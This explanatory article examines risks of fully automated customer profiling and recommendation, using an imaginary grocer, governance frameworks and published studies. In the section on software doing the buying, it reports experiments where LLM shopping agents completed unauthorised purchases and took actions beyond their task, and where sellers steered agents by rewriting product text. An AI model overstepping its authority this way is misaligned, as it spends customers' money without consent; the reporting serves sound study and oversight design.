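# Risks of customer profiling and recommendation systems that run without human oversight

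## How a system profiles customers and recommends without review

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the products, content or offers a person sees. Shops, streaming services, betting sites and delivery apps use them. The software personalizes its choices using a profile, which is what it records or infers about a customer, stored as labels, scores, text or a list of numbers. Most of these systems are fully automated, meaning that people design them and monitor their overall results but do not review individual recommendations before they take effect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that recommendations account for 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing at Netflix.

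Companies often defend the lack of review by saying that a bad recommendation does little harm, since the customer can scroll past it. That may well be right for much of what a shop sells. Judging this defense requires knowing what the system does between a customer's last click and the next page, and at which points, if any, a person can change the result.

An imaginary online grocer has 2 million customers and shows each of them 30 recommendations a day. Its system resembles ones that real companies have described in print.

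### One customer's route through the system

Ruth has shopped with the grocer for a year. On Sunday evening she searches for oat milk, scrolls past the ready meals, opens and closes the page for a curry kit, then orders oat milk, rice and dry cat food. The grocer's servers log all of this with times and prices, along with the products that appeared on her screen but that she didn't respond to.

Software then condenses the log into a profile. Ji, Saboo and colleagues (2026), in *Offline LLMs, Online Personalization*, describe the profile used at their employer, the American delivery company DoorDash. This "consumer memory block", as they call it, has separate sections for lasting preferences, habits, household, favourite brands and past purchases by category.

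When Ruth opens the app on Monday, the system has a fraction of a second to fill the page. It cannot score every product for her in that time, so a fast first stage, called retrieval, picks out a manageable set of candidates. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes catalogues of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a limit of tens of milliseconds for each stage. A grocer stocks far less, but the design is the same. In the music service that *Gryphon* (2026) describes, more than 15 candidate generators put forward 10,000 candidates per request, and a quick filter cuts them to 3,000 before the main ranking model runs. *Training with Missed Targets in Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out that an item omitted at retrieval cannot reach the later stage for that request. Anyone who audits only the final ranking will therefore not find out what retrieval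 missed.

A ranking model then predicts how likely Ruth is to click on, add to her cart or buy each remaining candidate, and a formula based on the grocer's goal uses those predictions to rank the candidates. Final rules remove duplicates and out-of-stock items and arrange the rest in titled rows. A DoorDash employee with two cats and no other pets used to see a pet shop's general best sellers, including dog products, but under the new system the first row was titled "Cat Dry Food".

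The system logs whether Ruth taps on something, and the grocer retrains its models on that log. This creates a feedback loop in which the system learns from behaviour that its earlier choices helped to shape.

### The forms a profile takes

The simplest profile is a set of labels, such as "vegetarian", "cat owner" and "weekly shopper", which marketers call segments. Either a rule or the customer can assign them. In Smart Shop, a feature of the American grocery service Instacart, customers choose from 14 dietary preferences and can add household details such as a baby or a pet. Chain Store Age reported that when the system's confidence in a preference is low, it displays a question such as "Show more low-carb options?"

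Predicted scores are more detailed. Ruth's might be 0.81 for buying cat food next week, 0.77 for oat milk and 0.02 for nappies. *GrocLM* (2026) describes a model that predicts which product categories a grocery business's customers will buy in the following week. Compared with the model then in use, it raised the number of additions to the cart per recommendation shown by 7.5%.

Modern recommenders rely heavily on vectors, which are lists of numbers that the system learns from behaviour. Suppose the grocer used only two numbers per vector. Ruth's vector is (0.9, 0.2) and the vector for oat milk is (0.8, 0.1). The system estimates how well they match by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

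Ruth and oat milk: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

For sirloin steak, at (−0.5, 0.6), the same sum gives −0.45 + 0.12 = −0.33, so the steak drops down her list. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them until high dot products coincide with things customers bought. An analyst might notice that the first number is high for people who buy plant-based food, but no one defined it that way, and it may track several habits at once. DoorDash uses 256 numbers where this example uses two. *Profile Generation with LLMs* (Miao, Song et al., 2025), also from DoorDash, describes such vectors as "opaque to humans" and hard to debug.

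The system may not even store a vector that someone could inspect. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models two million Netflix viewers by computing each person's current tastes from their viewing history, so the model doesn't need a separate set of learned numbers for every viewer. If the grocer worked this way, Ruth's profile would be her purchase history plus a very large function that computes her tastes from it.

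The newest form of customer profile is plain text. A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, reads a customer's orders and writes a description, such as "prefers spicy Sichuan dishes, avoids dairy", an example from Miao and colleagues. Their system gives the model the items, restaurants, prices and times of day, leaves countable facts such as average spending to ordinary code, and processes millions of customers. One attraction is that a customer or a support agent could correct the profile in ordinary English. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built on that idea, in which adding or deleting a phrase in the profile shifts the recommendations. But although people can read these profiles, no employee will check millions of them to find out whether "avoids dairy" reflects an allergy, a dislike,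 or a habit of buying milk elsewhere.

A single system can use all of these forms. The grocer might use Ruth's labels to exclude products, her vector to retrieve candidates, her scores to rank them and her text profile to title the rows.

### What people still do

Even when a system is "fully automated", the grocer's staff decide what it should increase (sales, say, or repeat visits), which data it may use and which products are in the catalogue. Until recently they often did more. Hasani, Shahidi and colleagues, in *Our Early Journey to Transform Instacart's Discovery Recommendations with LLMs*, describe an older arrangement in which employees defined each row on the page, with a title such as "Dairy" and a source of products, and software chose among the rows. In Instacart's newer system, an LLM creates the rows for each customer. DoorDash has made a similar change, and Ji and colleagues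 say that no human wrote the resulting rows.

After launch, people mostly look at overall figures. The standard tool is the A/B test, which shows two versions of a system to two random groups of customers and compares the totals. DoorDash's three-week test of its generated rows showed about 1% more orders for pet products. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) judged a ranking model for a delivery app by two target measures, the share of visits that ended in an order and the rate of first orders from an unfamiliar store. *T-REX* (2026) reports clicks, sales and profit for grocery recommendations at Amazon. Figures like these show whether a change worked on average, but they would look much the same if the change had served a few thousand customers badly.

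Employees do look at some individual outputs. At Instacart, they label samples that engineers use to calibrate an LLM that grades pages. That LLM checks only a small proportion of customers, and a cheaper model then screens every row. But nobody looks at Monday's recommendation to Ruth and decides whether she should get it, because human review "does not scale to per-consumer outputs", as Ji and colleagues write. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest note in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025) that platforms screening for harmful material also use automatic classifiers more commonly than manual review because of scale.

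Software is even starting to do the design work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that LLM agents at YouTube now propose changes to the recommender, write the code, train the new version and pick candidates for live testing. They can also propose changes to the reward, the quantity that training increases. Several of the agents' changes have launched. People still choose the final business measures and the limits the agents work within. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes a similar set of agents whose work a person must review before any live test begins.

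The usual vocabulary for all this comes from Singapore, where the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) set out three degrees of human involvement in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020):

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the software only advises, and nothing happens until a person acts. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision.
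- **Human-over-the-loop:** a person supervises and can take over or adjust the system while it runs, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the software carries out its decisions with no human oversight and no option of override. PDPC's first example is product recommendation.

PDPC recommends that a company choose among them mainly by how likely and how severe the harm is. The labels fit the grocer less neatly than the example suggests, because different decisions get different levels of oversight. A manager approves each new version before release, so a person is in the loop for releases. Engineers watch the running system and can restore the previous version, which puts them over the loop. People are out of the loop for each individual recommendation to Ruth. A company that advertises "human oversight" of its recommender may mean only that people oversee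 releases, even if no one reviews individual recommendations.

### Why companies leave people out

The grocer makes 30 recommendations a day to each of its two million customers, which comes to 60 million a day, or about 700 every second. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each, the grocer would need about 83,000 hours of labour a day, or more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

Companies also cite speed as a reason for skipping review, but speed rules out review only when a system generates recommendations in the fraction of a second before a page loads. DoorDash writes its rows in advance, in batches that can take up to a day, because an LLM is too slow and expensive to run while the customer waits. A person could in principle inspect some of those rows before they went live, but there are too many to inspect them all.

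Customers also gain from relevant recommendations, and the best evidence comes from furniture retail. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment on 9 million customers of the online retailer Wayfair that ran from January 2020 to December 2021. Some customers saw product lists based on their browsing, while others saw a standard list of best sellers. Those who saw the personalised lists were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. The fall in returns is informative because returns should rise if personalisation merely pressures people into buying. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) uses another large retail experiment to infer what the retailer's algorithm was designed to maximise. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalised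 rankings still substantially raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. The two results are less independent than they appear, because Zielnicki and colleagues identify the retailer in the second study as Wayfair too, and Zuber worked there.

Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, estimate that replacing Netflix's current recommender with a list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12%, and that going back to the method of a decade earlier would cut it by 4%. They decline to say precisely what this engagement is worth to viewers. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a retail experiment on 555,800 customers, in which those shown a less relevant home page used the search box more. Good recommendations apparently save effort, though the finding also suggests that shoppers can partly make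 up for bad ones.

Personalisation therefore seems to bring a real gain, at least for furniture. The gain is harder to measure for groceries, which people seldom return. However, none of these studies compared reviewed recommendations with unreviewed ones; the comparison at Wayfair was with another automatic list. The evidence supports fitting recommendations to the customer, which requires software at this scale, but it doesn't show what selective human checks would add or cost.

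### Shopping assistants built on language models

Some companies have tried to replace retrieval and ranking with a single generative model that produces the recommendations directly. So far, this has mostly improved the first stage, retrieval. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) cites results from OneRec, one of the first such systems. Showing users the model's own top choices did no better than the old pipeline, but having a second model select from its 512 candidates raised time in the app by 0.54%.

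The shopping assistant is a bigger change for the customer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a conversational system in which an LLM can look up current product information, query the catalogue and use the older recommendation pipeline as a tool. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes a grocery assistant of this kind, developed with DoorDash. A customer types "my usuals" or sets a limit of $25. A coordinating model splits the request into tasks for specialised models, which search, choose items and adjust quantities to fill the cart. Ruth then has to notice and remove anything that is wrong, rather than choosing which recommendations to add.

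Grading is also automatic, with an LLM judge marking whole conversations against a checklist. After calibration, its marks matched those of human reviewers 91.4% of the time, but only 80.2% of the time on personalisation, which includes whether the assistant respected dietary preferences. On 238 test conversations, the best version of the assistant passed 84.7% of all checks and 88% of the safety and compliance checks, which include food safety.

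## Judging whether the stakes are low enough to leave people out

Whether the grocer can run its recommender without human oversight depends first on how much harm the recommender can do. PDPC recommends that companies judge this by the severity and probability of harm, and gives them a four-box grid that rates each as low or high. It expects the meaning of "harm" to vary by trade, and contrasts a hospital's wrong diagnosis with a clothing shop's wrong suggestion.

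In PDPC's worked example, which closely resembles the grocer's case, an online shop wants to fully automate its food recommendations using browsing and purchase history. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that acts as PDPC under Singapore law, gives a slightly longer version in its *Annex C*. IMDA defines the harm as recommending products that don't meet customers' perceived needs. It reasons that the severity may be low because "individuals ultimately decide whether to make the purchase", and concludes that no human intervention is required. IMDA says the probability of harm could be high or low, depending on how well the software works, but its conclusion is the same in both cases.

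IMDA then adds a caveat missing from the 2020 framework. If the system consistently promoted sugary drinks to customers with a particular profile, and concern about diabetes grew after launch, the shop might have to adjust its models.

This caveat fits badly with the definition of harm a few lines earlier. A customer who likes cola and gets a recommendation for cola has her perceived need met, so the shop would count the recommendation as a success. Even a conscientious assessment could therefore miss the harm that IMDA itself mentions. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), written by Singapore researchers, data scientists and volunteers, made a similar complaint about the framework's first edition. The group warned that harms can be "counterintuitive and unexpected", that even experienced companies fail to anticipate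 them, and that no standard procedure can replace critical thinking by the staff who build and run the system.

### How much the customer decides

The argument that the customer decides what to buy has some merit. If the system wrongly guesses that Ruth wants biscuits, she loses a second or two and can still search for what she wants.

But Ruth can only reject a bad recommendation if she recognises it as bad. She knows she doesn't want sirloin steak, but she can't tell that the retrieval stage left out a cheaper oat milk, and she may not notice that her spending on crisps has crept up over six months.

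The way a shop presents its products also affects what people choose. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between pairs of products from a mock online shop. Product order shifted their choices by 4 percentage points, and messages such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted them by 9.9 points, about as much as a lower price did. A study of 30 people is weak evidence of how real shoppers behave, but even small effects add up across the grocer's 2 million customers. If each customer makes ten close choices a week and order shifts those choices by 4 points, it changes 800,000 purchases a week. The grocer could predict and steer that total even though each customer decided freely.

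Defaults are options that take effect unless the customer changes them, such as a basket already filled with last week's shopping. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of defaults on people as among the most robust in research on nudges, which are design choices that steer people without removing any option.

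The stakes also depend on how often the system makes recommendations. A customer who sees 30 a day sees 10,950 a year. If she turns down 999 out of every 1,000, she still buys about 11 things a year because the system suggested them. That is trivial if they are biscuits, but serious if they are bottles of wine and she is recovering from alcohol addiction.

### When software does the buying

The argument is much weaker when an AI agent chooses the products and completes the order. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to find out what influences such agents. Each page showed two rows of four Amazon listings from one of eight categories, which included toothpaste and toilet paper. For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios with shuffled positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned labels such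 as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Randomising these features let them separate the effect of each from the appeal of the product itself.

Position strongly affected the agents' choices. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product an estimated five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test with products that differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time when the difference was small. Sellers could also exploit the agents by having another AI model rewrite a product's description. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage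 points on average, although three-quarters of the rewrites had no measurable effect.

The mock shop had no detailed product pages, and in the main experiment the agents knew nothing about the customer's tastes. The study also didn't compare the agents with people. Cherep and colleagues did, giving 17 models the same kind of choice they gave people. Some of the agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points in response to features that shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 points.

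Newer models are still easy to steer. Halimeh and colleagues adapted an experiment on human shoppers and sent 3,600 agents, running on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, into a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories, such as milk, bread and pasta. With no nudge, agents picked the target product about half the time. When the shop had preselected it, they kept it 92% of the time, or 86% if the model reasoned at length first. When it carried a label for the highest customer satisfaction in its category, they picked it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

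*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three decision models, which pick among options without generating text. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices. A completed shop took them 5.8 seconds and cost $0.0012 on average, so one such order for each of the grocer's 2 million customers would cost about $2,400.

In both grocery experiments, the agents had no instructions that conflicted with the target product, so going along with the shop did their imaginary customer no harm. The results show that the shop's design largely determines the choices a customer leaves unspecified, and a request for "my usuals and something for dinner" leaves many. The experiments didn't test whether an agent would ignore an explicit instruction, such as one to avoid nuts.

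Many customers don't want to delegate the final step of a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let software complete a purchase. In the paper's own study, 15 people judged 270 possible purchases of clothes and hotel rooms and chose the furthest step they would allow an agent to take without asking. Even when the product suited the customer, the price was normal and returns were possible, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. The researchers then gave 16 models the same cases and told them that the customer did not want unnecessary interruptions. Depending on the model, the agents bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had not authorised it. The participants were playing assigned customers and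 often disagreed with one another, so these percentages are a rough guide to how often agents would overstep in a real shop. A simple price limit did work, as the models almost never bought an item that cost 20% more than the customer's stated maximum.

Asking the customer to approve each purchase doesn't reliably give her control, because people approve things they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do alone, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the task called for, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

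### What Singapore added for agents

The 2020 framework mentions reversibility only in a footnote, among other factors a company may consider. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as one of the main factors in how severe a failure would be, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change records or only read them. IMDA gives entering into a sale as an example of an action that may be hard to undo. It also lists factors that make failure more likely, including how freely the agent plans its own work and how complex the task is.

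By these criteria, the grocer's home page and a shopping assistant that pays for the order carry different risks, even if the same model picks the products in both. IMDA suggests requiring human approval at important steps. A company might require it for every payment, or only for those above a set amount. IMDA also accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do at scale, and warns that those who try may develop alert fatigue or come to trust the system too much.

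Neither list includes the number of people exposed or how unevenly the harm falls on them. IMDA describes the lists as incomplete, so a company is free to add both. For a business with 2 million customers, these factors can change whether the stakes count as low.

### From one recommendation to 60 million

PDPC's grid rates the harm from a decision about one individual. The grocer makes 60 million such decisions a day. Suppose that one recommendation in a million leads to serious harm, such as an allergic reaction:

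60,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 60 serious harms a day, or 21,900 a year

Each customer sees 10,950 recommendations a year, so at an assumed rate of one case per million recommendations, her annual risk is about 1.1%. A rate that sounds negligible for one recommendation is alarming over a year. The true rate may be far lower, since most groceries can't seriously hurt anyone, but even one in a billion would mean about 22 cases a year across all customers.

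Small losses add up in the same way. If the recommender leads each customer to spend an unneeded €0.50 a week:

€0.50 × 2,000,000 customers × 52 weeks = €52 million a year

Spread evenly across 2 million customers, a loss of €52 million a year is €26 each, which few people would notice. But it could also come entirely from 1% of customers. Those 20,000 people would each lose €2,600 a year, or €50 a week, while everyone else lost nothing. The average loss is €26 in both cases, and an A/B test that compares total sales would show the same increase, which would probably count as a good result.

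The sugary drinks raise the same difficulty. If 20,000 customers each buy two extra litres a week, average consumption across all customers rises by 20 millilitres. PDPC acknowledges that some risks appear only at group level. Its example is a stock recommendation tool that leads so many investors to make the same trade that the market becomes more volatile. The grocer's risk is different because the harm falls on individuals and barely shows in the average. To find it, the grocer would have to look at the customers whose purchases changed most.

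### Whether the grocer would notice and correct the harm

A more exact definition of low stakes comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The system can then be judged by its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. Mistakes are tolerable because retraining changes the system's behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens. Christiano was writing about advanced AI and used the definition to isolate one part of a harder problem, but it is also a demanding test for a shop deciding whether to leave people out.

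He states the goal mathematically. Let *T* be the number of decisions, *ρ* the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a result. The total loss, compared with a system that always behaved as intended, should grow no faster than:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

Total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions bring only twice the total loss, and the average loss per decision falls as the system keeps learning. Learning theory guarantees this for certain simple models. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

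The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before it learns from its mistakes, and the stakes are low only if that is small compared with everything at stake. If the grocer retrains daily, *k* is 60 million recommendations. If the worst recommendation wastes one cent's worth of a customer's time, *ρk* is €600,000, or 30 cents a customer, so the stakes are low even if every recommendation that day is as bad as possible. But if a single recommendation can put someone in hospital, *ρ* is so large that the formula offers no useful assurance.

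Christiano's argument also assumes that the system trains on the true value of each outcome, but the grocer's system trains on clicks and purchases. When Ruth ignores a curry kit, the system learns from its error overnight. But if a customer starts drinking more cola, the log records a series of successful recommendations, and the next version may recommend cola more often. Daily retraining doesn't correct this mistake because the system never receives the information it would need to do so, which makes *k* infinite in effect.

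Christiano saw that low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong together. He describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen slowly, but that still deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". The grocer's case is far more modest, and people could understand it if they looked. But the grocer has no reason to look unless someone outside the training process measures the harm.

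So the recommender meets Christiano's condition for irrelevant suggestions but not for harm that leaves no trace in sales data. Some harms fall in between. A customer who receives unsuitable food may complain, ask for a refund or cancel her account, all of which the grocer can count, but someone who gradually overspends may do none of these things.

### The case for leaving people out

The grocer doesn't necessarily need to hire people to review all 60 million recommendations, because for most of the catalogue, individual review would cost a great deal and prevent almost no harm. A reviewer who saw one recommendation for cola would rightly approve it. The harm comes from the pattern over months, which nobody can see by checking one item at a time. PDPC lists the practicality of human involvement among the factors to weigh.

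Frequent interruptions also have drawbacks. Shimizu and colleagues tested a second, cheaper model that checked whether the product information answered the customer's stated concern before an agent could buy. When the agents had their most permissive instructions, the checker stopped every purchase that lacked such evidence and asked for confirmation about a quarter as often as a system that always asks. The researchers created the gaps in evidence for the test, so the checker would probably do worse in a real shop. Still, the result suggests that a company can ask for confirmation selectively and keep much of the protection.

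IMDA's 2026 framework describes how Dayos, a business software firm, sorted its decisions this way. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the request. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. The case study reports cost savings but no error rates. Dayos also has an advantage over the grocer, because an employee whose password reset fails will say so immediately.

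### A test for each kind of recommendation

The grocer can take a similar approach by asking five questions about each kind of recommendation. The table applies them to three cases. Whether the law would treat the effect as significant is a separate issue.

| | Biscuits on the home page | Sugary drinks promoted to one group | Assistant that orders and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** What is the worst plausible result for one customer? | A wasted moment | Illness after years of heavy consumption | Unsafe food, or money she needed |
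| **Number exposed:** How many people see it, and how often? | Nearly everyone, daily | One group, daily | Everyone who uses the assistant, at every order |
| **Concentration:** How much of the harm falls on the worst-affected 1%? | Very little | Possibly nearly all | Probably a lot, on people with allergies or tight budgets |
| **Reversibility:** Can the company or customer undo it? | Nothing to undo | Poorly, once health has suffered | Refunds are possible, but not for the effects of food already eaten |
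| **Detectability:** What would reveal it, and how soon? | Ignored recommendations, overnight | Nothing in sales totals | Complaints and refunds within days, if the customer notices |
| **Decision** | Leave people out | Automate each choice, but have staff check purchases by group | Require approval before payment, with a spending limit |

The grocer shouldn't average the answers into one score, because a good answer to one question doesn't always make up for a bad answer to another. If a single recommendation could cause serious or permanent harm, the grocer needs a safeguard that works before the customer sees the recommendation, however rare the harm is. Random checks afterwards aren't enough, because if one recommendation in a million were harmful, an employee who inspected 1,000 a day would find one about every three years.

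When harm builds up gradually, a manager can judge the stakes by how much the worst-affected customers would lose before the company notices and fixes the problem. In the earlier example, 20,000 people overspent by €50 a week. Each loses €100 if the grocer catches this in two weeks, but €2,600 if it takes a year. A manager who wants to leave people out should therefore be able to say what measurement would reveal the harm, who checks it and how often. If no such measurement exists, the manager should assume the harm will continue for as long as the system runs.

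## Checking what the profile infers and whether the customer can see it

The biscuits count as low-stakes only if the grocer uses Ruth's orders just to guess what she wants to eat. The same orders can also support a sensitive inference, which is a guess, based on ordinary behaviour, about a private matter such as health, pregnancy, addiction or money trouble. Ruth may never have told the grocer about any such matter, and she may not know that the grocer's software has made such a guess.

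### How shopping reveals a pregnancy

The best-known case comes from the American retailer Target. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, describes a model that the statistician Andrew Pole built there. Target wanted to reach women in their second trimester, before competitors learned of the birth from public records, because new parents' shopping habits are unusually easy to change. (Advertisers still single out new parents for their weak brand loyalty, according to Marketplace's *The algorithm knows you have a baby, and it will exploit that* (2026).)

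Pole started with women who had disclosed their due dates by joining Target's baby registry, and looked for changes in what they bought as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Close to delivery, they bought scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls. Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He then ran the model on every regular female shopper in the database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

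None of these products gives much away by itself. Say 2% of the grocer's customers are pregnant, so the odds for any one of them are 2 to 98. Pregnant customers are three times as likely as others to buy unscented lotion, four times as likely to buy zinc and twice as likely to buy big bags of cotton balls. For a customer who buys all three, the odds become:

(2 × 3 × 4 × 2) to 98 = 48 to 98, or a probability of about 33%

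The figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes the three purchases are otherwise unrelated. Someone with eczema might buy the lotion and the cotton balls for the same reason, in which case 33% is too high.

There is good evidence that Target's model existed. Pole discussed it with Duhigg on the record and had already presented the project at an industry conference in 2010. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify any.

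The anecdote that made the case famous is much weaker evidence. A father supposedly complained to a store near Minneapolis that his teenage daughter had received coupons for baby clothes, then apologised when he learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg attributes this to one employee, and nothing in the article links the coupons to Pole's model. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who ran the conference. Siegel points out that Target hid its baby offers among unrelated ones, so a mailing based on the model shouldn't have alarmed a parent. Duhigg doesn't say when the disguised mailings began, so this argument isn't conclusive either. Even if the story is true, we can't infer from one correct guess how many women the model flagged by mistake.

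### What language models can infer

A language model already has general knowledge of what people buy and why, so it doesn't need the registry Target learned from or a statistician working specifically on pregnancy. Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, gave a model the Amazon purchase histories of 3,781 people and compared its guesses with those people's survey answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

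The model scored 0.82 for a recent pregnancy, 0.79 for a new child and 0.72 for wheelchair use. It scored only 0.60 for diabetes and 0.53 for alcohol, and did no better than chance for job loss and divorce. Purchases seem to reveal a condition mainly when it requires special products. The pregnancy score probably overstates how well a shop could spot a pregnancy early, because the survey asked about changes in 2021 while the purchase histories ran into 2022, so the data may have included nappies bought after the birth. The researchers also kept only people who reported at least one of the traits, so the scores could differ among ordinary customers.

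A version of this system now profiles tens of millions of customers at a major Japanese bank. Bank staff used to read individual transactions and write descriptions by hand, and they didn't try to infer life events. In the new system, a language model interprets about 50,000 common payment patterns, and software attaches the results to every customer whose payments match. Marketing staff can then search for customers using any description. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on the Amazon data, not on the bank's customers.

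Someone at Target had to decide to predict pregnancy, whereas the bank's system produces tags such as "homeowner adapting to a life-stage change" that nobody asked for. A grocer with a similar system therefore couldn't find out what it infers by listing the predictions managers had ordered. The grocer can still rule out some inferences in advance, as the researchers did with sexual orientation. Deleting personal details from the input is less reliable. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a paper on chatbot conversations, notes that this cannot fully prevent inference, because a model can combine remarks that are harmless separately. A shopping assistant that chats with Ruth every week would collect many such remarks.

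### Why most flagged customers may not have the condition

When a condition is rare, even a good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 2% of 100,000 customers have a condition, a model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 1,800 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly.

- Flagged correctly: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800
- Flagged wrongly: 98,000 × 5% = 4,900
- Share of flagged customers who have the condition: 1,800 ÷ 6,700 = 27%

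The model also misses 200 people who do have it. At the same rates, the grocer would falsely label 98,000 of its 2 million customers. This imaginary model would need an AUC above 0.85, which makes it better than the real model that predicted pregnancies from Amazon orders.

The problem doesn't show up in the overall accuracy figure. The model classifies 94.9% of customers correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of them. The problem doesn't show up in sales figures either. A flagged customer is about 13 times as likely as the average customer to have the condition, so offers aimed at flagged customers may sell very well even though most of those customers don't have it. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, suspected that Target mixed its baby offers with others because it knew that many of the women who received them would not be pregnant.

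How much these errors matter depends on what the grocer does with the label. A nappy coupon usually does no harm to someone without a baby. If the grocer passed the same label to an insurer, the insurer would be acting on a guess that is wrong nearly three times out of four. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar distinction for generative models in recommenders. They see a risk of harm when the system has inferred a trait wrongly and its output also depends too heavily on that trait.

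### Four ways a profile can harm a customer

A profile can reveal a private fact, label a customer incorrectly, keep a label after the customer's circumstances have changed, or affect a customer who never learns that the label exists.

A company can expose a customer's private information even when it seems to be trying to protect it. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026), a study of fertility-tracking apps, examined the code of the pregnancy app What to Expect. The app sends a user's stage and week of pregnancy to an advertising network. After a pregnancy loss, it leaves the stage blank, perhaps to keep the loss private. But few other situations appear to produce a blank, so the blank itself reveals the loss. The week number presumably also stops changing, which reveals the approximate date of the loss. The study documents what the app sends, not whether the network uses it.

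Recommendations can also expose what a company has inferred about a customer. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used records of the Facebook ads shown to 891 Australian volunteers. From the ads alone, a language model correctly identified a person's gender 75% of the time and their preferred party 40% of the time, compared with about 50% and 20% for random guesses weighted by population figures. The researchers warn that an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect ads and profile people, though they simulated this attack and did not find anyone carrying it out. If a grocer's home page showed a customer a row of pregnancy vitamins, anyone who saw the screen could tell without a model that the grocer had inferred a pregnancy.

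Customers can find wrong labels when they get to see their profiles. Hazem Salem of Oregon used a state privacy law to obtain the 62-page profile that the supermarket chain Kroger kept on him. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* recounts that the profile described him as a woman with a high school education, a household of two and an income of about $66,000, when he is a man with a college degree, a family of three and a six-figure income. Kroger says that it chooses discounts mainly from past purchases but may also use demographic data, so an outsider can't tell whether the errors cost him any money.

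Income seems especially hard to infer. The model that Chen and colleagues used chose the correct one of 12 income brackets for only 9% of people, no better than always naming the most common bracket, although its errors were smaller on average. This result is a reason to distrust any label about money trouble, which is among the labels a shop is most tempted to act on.

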